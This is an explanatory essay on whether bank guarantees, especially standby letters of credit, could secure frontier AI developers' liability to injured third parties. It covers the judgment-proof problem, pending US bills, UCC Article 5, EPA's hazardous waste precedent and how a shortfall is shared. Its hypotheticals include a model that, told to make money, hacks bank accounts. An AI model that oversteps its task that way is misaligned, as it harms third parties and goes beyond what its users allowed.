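# Bank guarantees as financial backing for frontier AI developers' liability

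## What a bank guarantee is and why AI liability might need one

A bank guarantee is a bank's written promise to pay a named party a stated sum if the bank's customer fails to pay or perform. Exporters, builders, landlords and government agencies ask for guarantees when they doubt a counterparty's credit, or when checking it would cost more than it is worth. In the United States the usual form is the standby letter of credit, under which the bank pays once the named party presents certain documents. Banks elsewhere more often issue a demand guarantee, which is payable on a demand that meets its terms. The two are equivalent for most purposes. Both are forms of financial assurance, meaning evidence given in advance that money will be available to pay an obligation if the party that owes it cannot pay.

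Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A failure or misuse of one of these models could injure many people who never dealt with the developer, and the damages could exceed what the developer owns. A bank might guarantee payment of those damages much as it guarantees payment of an invoice. Whether this is practical depends on how bank guarantees work, which is easiest to see in trade.

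### A sale between strangers

A company in Ohio agrees to sell $2 million of machine tools to a factory in Vietnam that it has never dealt with. The factory wants sixty days after delivery to pay. The seller cannot judge the factory's accounts with much confidence, and if the factory didn't pay, the seller would have to sue in a foreign court. So the seller asks for a standby letter of credit, and the factory pays its bank a fee to issue one for $2 million. The factory is called the applicant, the bank is the issuer and the Ohio company is the beneficiary.

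Usually the factory pays on day sixty, the letter expires and the bank keeps its fee. If the factory does not pay, the seller sends the bank the papers the letter calls for, typically a copy of the invoice and a signed statement that it is overdue, and the bank pays the $2 million. Bankers call this a draw. The bank then has recourse against the factory, meaning a right to recover what it has paid. A careful bank will already hold collateral, which is property the factory has pledged and the bank may take if the factory does not repay.

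The seller still bears credit risk, but now relies on the bank's credit instead of the factory's. This is better for the seller mainly because outsiders can judge a bank's credit. Banks publish accounts, regulators supervise them, and agencies rate them. A seller who also doubts the Vietnamese bank can pay a bank at home to add its own promise.

Nobody put $2 million aside before the draw. If the seller had insisted on a cashier's check, the factory would have given its bank the $2 million first, and the bank would then have written a check on itself, taking no credit risk on the factory. A standby letter is unfunded credit. The bank has in effect agreed to make a loan just after its customer has failed to pay somebody else, when lending is especially risky. This difference is crucial for AI developers, though it is easy to miss because both instruments reach the seller as a piece of paper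 with a bank's name on it. A developer with $5 billion to spare could put the money in trust for future victims and would hardly need a bank's credit, while a developer without the $5 billion would be asking the bank to lend it.

### Five promises compared

Three other instruments do related work, and writers on liability sometimes use their names interchangeably.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Is the money set aside in advance? | Can the payer recover it from the customer? | Defences against paying |
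|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier's check | The bank | Yes, the customer pays the bank the full sum when buying the check | No need, since the customer has already paid | Very few, such as forgery or alteration |
| Standby letter of credit or demand guarantee | The bank, on a complying demand; the beneficiary normally makes one only after the customer has defaulted | No, unless the bank insists on cash collateral | Yes, in full | Documents that do not comply; fraud |
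| Ordinary guarantee | The customer; the guarantor pays on default | No | Yes | Most defences the customer has against the debt, plus some of the guarantor's own |
| Surety bond | The customer; the surety, usually an insurance company, pays after looking into the default | No | Yes, under an indemnity agreement | Most of the customer's defences, plus the conditions of the bond |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, above any deductible, once its customer is liable or settles | Partly: insurers hold reserves against their whole pool of policies, not the full limit of each | Generally no | Exclusions, policy limits, misstatements by the customer, late notice |

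The columns that matter most for accidents are defences and recovery. A guarantor or surety can usually argue that its customer never owed the debt, but a bank that has issued a standby letter must pay when it receives the right documents, whatever the parties are disputing. Liability insurance moves a loss from the customer to the insurer, so the insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is. The other instruments leave the loss with the customer for as long as the customer can bear it. A bank issuing a standby letter for an AI developer would therefore care about accidents indirectly, as one of several things that could leave the developer unable to repay.

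The Ohio seller gets its letter of credit because it can refuse to ship. People who may lose their savings, or a relative, to a misbehaving AI system have no chance to bargain beforehand, so a legislature, a regulator or perhaps a large customer would have to demand any guarantee for them.

### The judgment-proof problem

Developers would be unlikely to obtain a guarantee voluntarily. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court may award. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the consequences in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Victims are left without full compensation, but the paper deals mostly with how being judgment-proof affects a firm's earlier decision about how careful to be.

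Suppose a firm has assets *A* and might cause harm *H*. If it spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the firm cannot lose more than it has. Under strict liability, where it must pay for harm however careful it was, it therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·min(*A*, *H*) and ignores any harm beyond *A*.

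Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm over the coming year. A precaution, such as a longer period of testing before release, would cost $150 million and cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution is worth more than three times its price. But the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $200 million to $100 million. It would be spending $150 million to save $100 million, so it skips the precaution. Any firm worth less than $15 billion would do the same in this position.

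The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would treat the longer testing period as reasonable care, a firm that adopts it avoids liability and saves the whole $200 million, which is more than the precaution costs. With these numbers, only firms worth less than $7.5 billion would skip it. This weakens the case for strict liability for AI, though it assumes courts know which precautions were reasonable and can find out whether the firm took them.

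The same arithmetic explains why such a firm leaves itself uninsured. Fair insurance against the full $50 billion would cost 2 percent of that, or $1 billion a year, while the firm's own expected loss is only $200 million a year. The rest of the premium would protect other people. A standby letter is an even worse purchase for the firm, because the bank can demand that the firm repay whatever the bank pays out.

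Whether a company is "worth $10 billion" should be judged by what claimants could actually collect after the accident. If investors value the company on its future profits, that amount may be much less than its valuation a month earlier.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that liability gives an AI company no financial reason to guard against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalization. It proposes supplementing liability with safety rules set in advance. Such rules may well lead companies to take the missing precautions, but they would not provide the missing $40 billion for damages.

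### Paying victims and inducing care

Financial assurance aims both to compensate victims and to encourage precaution, and an instrument can do one without the other. Suppose a bank issues a standby letter for the $40 billion that the firm could not pay, setting aside whether any bank could promise that much. After the accident, the victims collect all $50 billion, but the firm still loses only $10 billion. If the bank charged a flat fee, the firm would have no more reason to do the testing than before, and would skip it.

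Now suppose the bank can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution and charges a fee equal to the bank's expected loss. That fee is $800 million (2 percent of $40 billion) without the longer testing and $400 million with it. The testing therefore saves the firm $400 million in fees and $100 million in its own expected losses. These savings equal the full $500 million benefit to society, so the firm pays for the testing. A guarantee thus restores the incentive to take care only to the extent that the bank can observe care and reward it through the fee or the conditions it sets. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance, which restores the incentive when insurers can observe what their customers do and may weaken it when they cannot.

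The threat of a civil penalty may make a firm more careful, but the money goes to the government, and paying it leaves the firm with less to compensate the people it harmed.

### What American law now requires of developers

The default rule in the United States is negligence. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. A developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no contract. In one of their examples, a company tests its own model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company may be liable for the damage if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts would consider whether it had broken any safety statute and whether it had followed industry standards.

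Courts might hold AI developers strictly liable, but the law is unsettled. Courts impose strict liability on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add others. Developers might also face strict liability under product liability law, which is partly strict in many states. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that there is little case law on whether software counts as a product, and that most courts are inclined to say it doesn't unless it is built into a physical object. That has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, discussed in the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go forward.

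A claimant would face other obstacles. Somebody whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. If a criminal misused the model, the outcome depends largely on whether the court thinks the misuse was foreseeable, and states may disagree on this, as they have over gun manufacturers. Judges sometimes look for ways to limit liability that they consider enormous. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years, occasionally decades, can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. This delay is especially relevant to financial security, because a developer that could have paid when the accident happened may no longer exist by the time of the judgment.

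No American law appears to require a frontier developer to show that it could pay damages. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet such requirements and still lack the money to pay a court judgment.

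### The ARCH model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a much stricter proposal in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislators to copy. It would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for the catastrophic harm their models cause. They would be liable even if the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

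Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months. Victims of smaller harms would rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill leaves in place. The bill's liability for property damage starts at $1 billion and has no upper limit, so even the minimum would strain many companies.

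A claim could also reach court more than a decade after a developer releases a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy. The developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, and victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Any security for such a claim would therefore have to last more than a decade.

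The bill does not require developers to hold insurance, a bond, a guarantee or any other security. This is odd given its sponsors' reasons for it. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, describes harms "on a magnitude no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" but does not say whether the developer could absorb them. It also argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. For the $10 billion firm facing a $50 billion harm, that incentive is one-fifth of what it should be. Limited assets dilute incentives less under a negligence rule, but the institute has a good reason to prefer strict liability, which is that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's own laboratory. That reason supports pairing strict liability with required security, which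 the bill does not do.

Other provisions would make damages slightly easier to collect. All the frontier developers in a model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any solvent one. This would not help if one developer trained the model from scratch, because there would be no other developer in the chain to collect from. The definition of a developer also includes anyone who controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of its models, so a rich parent company that runs the laboratory would be liable, but not a rich shareholder that takes no part in running it.

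The same test excludes passive investors and lenders. That exclusion would matter greatly to a bank considering a guarantee, because without it the bank might fear that promising $1 billion for a developer had exposed it to liability for the other $49 billion. The wording looks broad enough to cover a bank that sets conditions and reads audit reports. Still, a bank is safest from liability under this test if it takes no part in how the developer works, while the bank in the worked example improved safety by finding out whether the developer had done its testing.

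The bill's indemnity clause is more troublesome because, read literally, it would void developers' liability insurance. It covers any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. According to the institute's summary, the clause is meant to stop developers from pushing liability onto their smaller business customers. It probably wouldn't void a standby letter, since the bank pays the victims and then recovers the money from the developer, which is close to the opposite of an indemnity. A legislator who wanted developers to carry insurance would have to redraft the clause.

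The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also published a companion model bill that designates frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. This would settle, for one state, the question that courts have been answering case by case.

### The bills in Congress

Federal interest in liability grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expected fights over who would pay. The same month, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

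The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet*. For example, a developer would be liable if a user told its model to make money and the model did so by hacking into bank accounts. Under present law, the victim would have to persuade a court that the developer was careless and should have foreseen the theft. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2.

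Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors mention any duty to hold insurance or other security. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, which are ways of getting developers to take care. It also presents the bill as a minimum standard that states may build on. Hashim and colleagues say that neither this bill nor its two rivals, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore pass something like the ARCH Act with an added security requirement and expect it not to be overridden. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a regulator with that power is well placed to ask for proof of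 funds.

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance or post a bond. The closest proposal comes from outside Congress. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer with the developers' own money at stake.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, indirectly makes a developer's solvency matter. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Deployers, the businesses that use a developer's system, could also be liable for modifying or misusing it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer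 has gone bankrupt, a hospital or shop that used its system may have to stay in the case, in effect acting as an unpaid guarantor without having agreed to it. The ARCH Act would exempt independent deployers from liability under its own terms, so if a developer with no partners in the chain runs out of money, victims have nobody else to collect from under the Act.

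## How an injured person's claim would become a payment

If a state does require security, and a developer obtains a standby letter of credit for people its models may injure, an injured person still needs a document that the bank will accept. Getting that document is most of the difficulty in accident law, though in trade it is so easy that hardly anyone thinks about it.

### The bank reads documents and stays out of the dispute

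A bank must pay when it receives the right documents, whatever the parties are disputing. Lawyers call this the independence principle. In the United States it is part of Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted with small variations. Under section 5-103, the bank's obligation is independent of both the contract between applicant and beneficiary and the bank's own arrangement with the applicant. The bank therefore can't refuse to pay the Ohio seller on the grounds that the factory says the machine tools were faulty or has stopped paying the bank's fee.

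Under section 5-108, the bank must pay if the documents appear on their face to comply strictly with the letter's terms. After receiving them, it has a reasonable time, but never more than seven business days, to pay or to tell the beneficiary of any defects. It generally cannot rely later on a defect it failed to mention. If the letter contains a condition but names no document that would prove it, the bank must ignore the condition.

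A careless drafter could break the rule on conditions by making a letter of credit payable "if the developer's model caused the injury" without specifying who decides. The drafter may have meant to protect the developer, but the bank would have to disregard those words and pay on the demand alone. Alternatively, a court might find the condition so central that the document was never a letter of credit.

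Two sets of international rules, both published by the International Chamber of Commerce, work in much the same way and apply when the parties write them into the instrument. The International Standby Practices (ISP98) cover standby letters, and the Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees (URDG 758) cover demand guarantees. Both make the bank's promise independent and require it to disregard conditions that no document can prove. URDG 758 gives the bank five business days to examine a demand. It also requires the beneficiary to state how the applicant has broken its obligations, though the bank doesn't check whether the statement is true.

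The main exception is fraud. The New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014) gives that state's version of section 5-109. It applies when the papers appear to be in order but one of them is forged or materially fraudulent, or when payment would facilitate a material fraud by the beneficiary. The bank may then pay or, if it acts in good faith, refuse. But it must pay if the demand comes from certain innocent parties, such as a second bank that has already honoured its own promise to the beneficiary. The applicant can ask a court for an injunction to stop the payment. To grant one, the court must find that the applicant is more likely than not to succeed in its claim of fraud, and that anyone the order may harm is adequately protected against loss.

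This exception would seldom help an AI developer. Someone who honestly but wrongly believes that a model emptied their bank account is not committing fraud, and neither is a claimant who puts a high value on a real injury.

An applicant who thinks the bank should not have paid must usually pursue the beneficiary. Under section 5-110, reproduced in Public.Law's *Warranties*, a beneficiary who has been paid warrants that there was no fraud or forgery. It also warrants to the applicant that the demand broke no agreement between them. If the Ohio seller collects $2 million for tools it never shipped, the factory can sue to get the money back. The seller holds the money during the dispute, which is much of the reason it wanted the letter.

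### An invoice and an injury

Paying first and arguing later is fair in trade because the parties settled the important questions before the bank became involved. The contract names the debtor, and the invoice gives the price and the due date. A seller's signed statement that an invoice is overdue is usually true, and a false one is easy to expose. The buyer also chose the seller and agreed to the letter's terms.

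An injury claim differs in all these respects. If a patient falls ill after a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the parties could dispute whether the developer was careless. Strict liability would remove that question, but they could still dispute whether the doctor would have made the same mistake without the system, and whether the patient's loss is $40,000 or $4 million. Courts hold trials to answer such questions, and until someone has answered them, the patient can show the bank only an accusation.

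The developer would also find it harder to recover a wrongful payment. The patient has no agreement with the developer that could be breached, so the developer could rely only on the warranty against fraud. Even if there was fraud, the developer might have to sue thousands of people who had already spent the money.

Someone other than the bank therefore has to decide the dispute, and the letter has to name a document that records the decision. ISP98, as published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), defines a document broadly, to include any representation of fact, law, right or opinion that a bank can examine for compliance with the letter. A bank can thus accept a judgment or an inspector's opinion as readily as an invoice, provided its staff can tell by reading it whether it is the document the letter requires.

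### Choosing the trigger

The table compares five possible triggers. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has yet drawn on such a letter for an AI accident.

| Trigger | How fast it pays | How easy it is to abuse | What a bank could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's bare demand | Within days | Very easy if anybody may claim | Simple for the bank, but workable only with a named and trustworthy beneficiary |
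| A settlement signed by claimant and developer | Within days of signing, but agreement may take months or years | Fairly easy: the two may collude, or the developer may refuse to sign | Yes, if the letter fixes the wording |
| A final judgment | After years, sometimes decades | Hard | Yes |
| A regulator's certificate | After weeks or months of investigation | Moderately easy: officials may make mistakes or yield to political pressure | Yes, if the letter names the office that signs |
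| A measured event | Within days or weeks of the measurement | Hard, if neither side controls the measurement | Yes, if a named body certifies the figure |

Guarantees payable on a bare demand are common in construction, where a contractor gives one to a single customer it knows. If any member of the public could make a demand, a few large false claims could exhaust the guarantee before any genuine victim had time to claim.

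A signed settlement is ordinarily good evidence that a claim is valid, because the developer must repay whatever the bank pays and so has reason to resist bad claims. That reason disappears as bankruptcy approaches, because a developer that can't repay the bank loses little by signing. It may then be generous to claimants it likes, such as business partners. A financially healthy developer may instead withhold its signature until victims accept half of what they are owed.

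Requiring a final judgment gives the developer and the bank the most protection but makes victims wait longest. It could also keep victims from collecting if the developer goes bankrupt, which is when they need the bank's money. American law automatically halts most lawsuits against a company that files for bankruptcy, so victims might be unable to get the judgment the letter requires. A well-drafted letter would therefore also accept a bankruptcy court order allowing the claim.

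A regulator could trigger payment before any trial by sending the bank a certificate. It might state that a developer's model caused a particular incident, that the developer is not paying, and that valid claims will probably exceed a certain sum. The bank would be content with this because it only has to check the wording and the signature, but the developer would reasonably want a hearing before an official could make it liable to repay the bank billions. The regulator would also need staff who can investigate what a frontier model did and why.

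Catastrophe bonds can use a measurement, such as wind speed or an earthquake's magnitude, to decide whether investors lose their money. AI accidents have no similar measurement. Officials can count deaths or the hours a power grid was down, but the count would be the same if a storm or a human hacker had caused the harm. A measurement might still help set the amount of the payment once somebody has established the cause.

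No single trigger for payment is both quick and reliable enough, so it is probably best to separate the bank's payment from the payments to victims. A regulator's certificate or an early court order would require the bank to pay money into a trust, and later settlements and judgments would determine who receives it. The developer's other creditors could not reach the money while claims were being resolved. The drawback is that the developer may owe its bank billions before any individual has proved a claim.

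### The hazardous waste letter

US hazardous waste regulation offers a precedent for using letters of credit to pay injured third parties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the owners and operators of hazardous waste facilities to show that they could pay for injuries and property damage to third parties. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1988) explains that insurers began to abandon pollution coverage in 1984 and 1985, and that those that remained charged more for less coverage. Some operators could no longer get the insurance the rules called for. EPA still required them to show they could pay, but let them use letters of credit, surety bonds and trust funds as well.

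The eCFR's *Liability requirements*, the federal government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, sets these minimum sums, which exclude the cost of defending lawsuits:

| Kind of accident | Per occurrence | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, such as an explosion | $1 million | $2 million |
| Gradual, such as a leak from a landfill | $3 million | $6 million |
| Both, under combined coverage | $4 million | $8 million |

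The requirement for gradual accidents applies mainly to landfills, surface impoundments and similar sites. EPA's regional administrators may raise or lower the amounts for a particular facility according to its risk. EPA said in 1988 that it had based the amounts on past damage cases and doubled them to set the yearly totals, in case a firm faced more than one claim in a year. When it reviewed the amounts in 1986, it found little evidence to use because few cases had reached a final judgment. A regulator setting an amount for AI developers would have even less evidence.

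Operators may use one or more of the instruments. They need none of them if they pass a financial test, which requires, among other things, tangible net worth of at least $10 million and at least six times the yearly total. Letters of credit will therefore tend to come from operators that cannot pass the test, or that cannot find affordable insurance.

The current rule requires operators to use EPA's exact wording for the letter. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1992) contains the wording as revised that year. A claimant who deals directly with the bank must send it a draft (a written order to pay) and either a certificate of valid claim or a final court order against the operator. The operator and the claimant both sign the certificate, which states the sum to be paid and that the claim falls outside a list of exclusions, such as injuries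 to the operator's own employees and accidents involving its vehicles.

EPA wanted a payment trigger that would not require the bank or the agency to judge disputes. In 1988, EPA explained that it assessed an instrument's suitability partly by whether it could work without making the agency a "claims adjuster". The certificate also lets an operator settle with one victim without conceding liability in a public document that other victims could use against it. An AI developer facing thousands of similar claims would value this protection highly.

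The 1988 rule drew banks into disputes more than EPA had hoped because, as EPA described it in 1992, the bank had to determine whether a claim was valid and should be paid. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, challenged the rule in court, and EPA agreed in a settlement to change it. The revised rule lets an operator set up a standby trust, which stays empty until there is a claim, and name an independent trustee as the beneficiary of the letter of credit. Under the prescribed wording, the trustee has to present only a draft to the bank. The trustee may draw only after receiving a signed certificate or a final court order, but the bank never sees either document. EPA expected this change to make letters of credit easier to obtain. The current rule keeps the trust optional and requires that a federal or state agency regulate and examine the trustee's operations.

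Naming a trustee also shifts the job of catching fraud from the bank to the trustee. If a claimant deceives the trustee with forged medical records, the trustee's draft is still genuine and the trustee has defrauded nobody, so the bank would probably have no ground under section 5-109 for refusing to pay. A trust for AI victims would need its own investigators and a right to recover money from dishonest claimants.

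The limits per occurrence would be harder to apply to AI than to waste. An explosion at a disposal site is plainly one occurrence. If a flawed model gives harmful medical advice to 3,000 people over eight months, lawyers could dispute whether that was one occurrence or 3,000, and the amount the bank owes might depend on the answer. Setting a single limit for the whole letter would avoid this dispute.

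EPA's hazardous waste rule is mainly a precedent for the form of the letter. The banks EPA contacted before 1988 said they would consider issuing such letters for established customers, and EPA expected customers to need adequate collateral. This is weak evidence of whether banks would issue a letter for $5 billion, which is 625 times the largest yearly minimum in the rule.

### Dividing $5 billion among $8 billion of claims

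Suppose a developer's AI agents run pumps and valves for chemical plants, and a flawed update leads them to open the wrong valves in several states over one weekend. In the end 12,000 people and businesses establish valid claims of $8 billion, of which $3 billion is for deaths and injuries and $5 billion for property and lost business. The developer has stopped paying its debts. Its banks have issued a $5 billion letter to a trustee, payable against the trustee's draft and a regulator's certificate. The claims might proceed as follows:

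1. The regulator investigates for four months. It then certifies that the developer's agents caused the releases, that the developer is not paying, and that valid claims will probably exceed $5 billion.
2. The trustee sends the draft and the certificate to the banks. Their staff compare the wording with the letter, ask nothing about valves, and pay $5 billion into the trust within seven business days.
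3. The trustee advertises for claims and sets a deadline eighteen months away. Some claimants submit settlements or judgments. A panel assesses the others under a published scale, and anyone who disagrees with the panel can go to court.
4. The trustee makes a first payment before the deadline, since injured people need money for treatment, but keeps enough back to treat later claimants equally.
5. Once the total is known, the trustee pays each claimant the balance of their share.

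The first payment is the hardest to get right, because the trustee does not yet know how large the shortfall will be. Suppose $5 billion is available, the panel has approved $2 billion of claims after six months, and the trustee thinks the total could reach $10 billion. The trustee can safely pay 50 cents on the dollar for each approved claim at first, because $5 billion would cover half of $10 billion. If the total turns out to be $8 billion, everyone is entitled to 62.5 cents, and the early claimants receive another 12.5. Had the trustee paid the first $2 billion in full, only $3 billion would have been left for the other $6 billion of claims, and later claimants would have received 50 cents on the dollar.

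Equal percentages are only one way to share a shortfall. Federal rules for underground fuel tanks, which the eCFR's *Drawing on financial assurance mechanisms* sets out, put the cost of necessary clean-up first and then pay injured third parties in the order in which their certificates or court orders arrive. The prescribed trust agreement for hazardous waste has no rule for sharing a shortfall, though it gives the trustee a general power to compromise claims. Here is what three rules would mean for the $5 billion in the example:

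| Rule | Deaths and injuries ($3 billion claimed) | Property and business losses ($5 billion claimed) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | $1.875 billion | $3.125 billion |
| Deaths and injuries first | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Order of arrival | Anything from nothing to $3 billion | Anything from $2 billion to $5 billion |

Paying claims in the order they arrive is tolerable when a leaking tank has harmed a few neighbours. With 12,000 claimants, it would favour people with simple losses and quick lawyers, and the trust might be empty before people whose illness took a year to diagnose could claim. The same would happen without a trustee if the letter named all injured third parties as beneficiaries and the bank paid them in the order they claimed.

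Putting deaths and injuries first is easier to defend than paying every claim the same percentage, because many businesses will have insured their property. Uninsured businesses would recover only 40 cents on the dollar. The rule should also specify how insurers' claims rank. An insurer that has paid for a burnt warehouse normally takes over the owner's claim against whoever caused the fire. Without a provision for this, insurers could take a large part of the trust ahead of people with no other source of compensation.

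A drafter could let the trustee draw on the letter in instalments as claims succeed, and take the full sum only if a shortfall looked likely or the letter was about to expire. If the trustee instead drew all $5 billion at once and valid claims came to only $1 billion, the other $4 billion would sit idle in trust while the developer owed it to the banks.

The developer still owes whatever the trust cannot pay, which is $3 billion in this example. Victims would have to pursue that debt alongside the developer's other creditors, who might now include the banks.

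### Claims that outlast the letter

Documents claiming payment under a letter of credit have to reach the bank while the letter is still in force. In the ICC's text of ISP98, the expiration date is the last day for a complying presentation. This deadline applies even if the accident happened months before the letter expired. An insurance policy, by contrast, may cover an accident that happens during the policy year even if the claim comes much later.

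Banks usually issue standby letters for a year at a time, with automatic renewal unless the bank gives notice. EPA's prescribed letter for hazardous waste has a term of at least a year and requires the bank to give at least 120 days' notice if it will not renew. Suppose such a letter expires on December 31, and a serious accident in March leads the bank to give notice in August. The victims then have until the end of December to obtain a settlement or a final judgment, which is far too little time for a contested claim.

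The prescribed wording lets the trustee draw only on a certificate or a court order, so the trustee cannot draw just because the bank has declined to renew. EPA thought in 1988 that 120 days would be long enough for an operator to find a replacement, and that stricter terms would make the instruments harder to get. This view is reasonable when a bank leaves for its own reasons, but much less so when it leaves because of an accident, since other banks will also know about the accident.

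Automatic renewal is also less dependable than many people assumed. Global Trade Review's *US court rulings cast doubt on 'evergreen' standby letters of credit* describes two recent cases. In 1985 a small Illinois bank issued a $320,608 letter to the state's Department of Natural Resources, in case a coal company failed to meet the terms of its mining permit. The company collapsed in 2005 and the department tried to draw on it in 2016, but a state appeals court held in March 2025 that the letter had expired decades earlier. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York reached a similar conclusion about a $950,000 letter from 2017 that secured a trucking company's insurance. The judge read the renewal clause as allowing only one extension, even though the issuers had never sent notice of non-renewal.

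The New York clause extended the letter for one year from its expiration date "or any future expiration date". Sylvester, Baumgaertner and Cruz warn in *The Growing Trend to Limit Automatic Renewals of Letters of Credit* (2026) that similar wording is extremely common. They consider a model clause for ISP98 letters much safer because it provides for "successive" one-year extensions and sets a final date after which the letter cannot renew. EPA's 1992 wording renews the letter on "each successive expiration date", which looks better than the New York clause, but it sets no final date. A bank could therefore argue that the letter is perpetual, and under Article 5 a perpetual letter expires after five years.

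For AI, no final date would be obviously late enough, because the Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill gives victims six years to sue from when they discover the injury, with no outer limit. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights in January 2027 and somebody misuses them to cause a catastrophe in late 2031, just within the bill's five-year period for released weights. A victim who discovers a resulting illness in 2034 could sue as late as 2040 and might win a final judgment in 2043. A one-year letter issued at release would need sixteen consecutive renewals to still be in force then. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, the five-year period doesn't apply, so there is also no limit on when the catastrophe could occur.

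The hazardous waste rule largely avoids this problem by letting the coverage end. Once the operator and an engineer certify that a facility has closed properly, EPA releases the operator from the duty to maintain coverage. No one can certify that a model has been shut down when its weights are on thousands of other people's computers.

The usual remedy for the expiry of a letter of credit is a right to draw the full sum into trust if the customer doesn't replace the letter in time. Surety bonds for closing hazardous waste sites work this way, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. If the surety cancels a bond and the operator doesn't provide approved replacement security within 90 days, the surety becomes liable and must pay into a standby trust. The fuel tank rules apply a similar remedy to letters of credit, requiring the bank to pay into trust if the owner has not found a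 replacement within 60 days of notice and officials also know or suspect that a tank has leaked.

A right to draw when the bank declines to renew its letter would protect AI victims whose claims are still in court, but it could also ruin the developer. Suppose a developer has $7 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, so it has seven months to raise more money. Its bank declines to renew a $5 billion letter, and no other bank will take over. The trustee draws the $5 billion and the developer has to repay the bank at once, which leaves it only two months to raise money. No victim has yet proved a claim, and perhaps none ever will. The trust would eventually return any money it did not need, but the developer might have failed a decade earlier.

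The right to draw would also change how banks behave. A bank that could let the letter expire might wait to see how an investigation turned out. But if refusing to renew will oblige it to pay $5 billion, it will want to refuse while the developer can still repay it. A cautious bank would therefore give notice at the first sign of trouble, and so cause the crisis it feared. Other banks would also hesitate to take over the letter, because they could leave later only by finding a successor or paying.

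The condition in the fuel tank rules would soften this by preventing a draw when nobody suspects an accident. It suits AI less well, because inspectors can test the soil around a tank, while a model's part in a fraud or an illness may stay hidden for years. The letter could instead limit the draw to a court's or regulator's estimate of pending claims. It could also require a year's notice instead of 120 days, or keep the bank bound after the expiry date for accidents that happened before it. Either of the last two changes would expose the bank for longer, and the bank would charge for that.

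Five $1 billion letters from different banks, expiring in different years, could also replace the single $5 billion letter. If one bank then pulled out, the developer would have to find $1 billion in cash, which it might survive. After a serious accident, though, all five banks would probably want to pull out as soon as the terms of their letters allowed.

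## How a bank judges its customer, and what it would find in an AI developer

A standby letter commits a bank to a possible loan, so the bank's credit staff will study the developer's accounts, debts and prospects much as they would before lending it the same sum.

### What a bank wants to know before it signs

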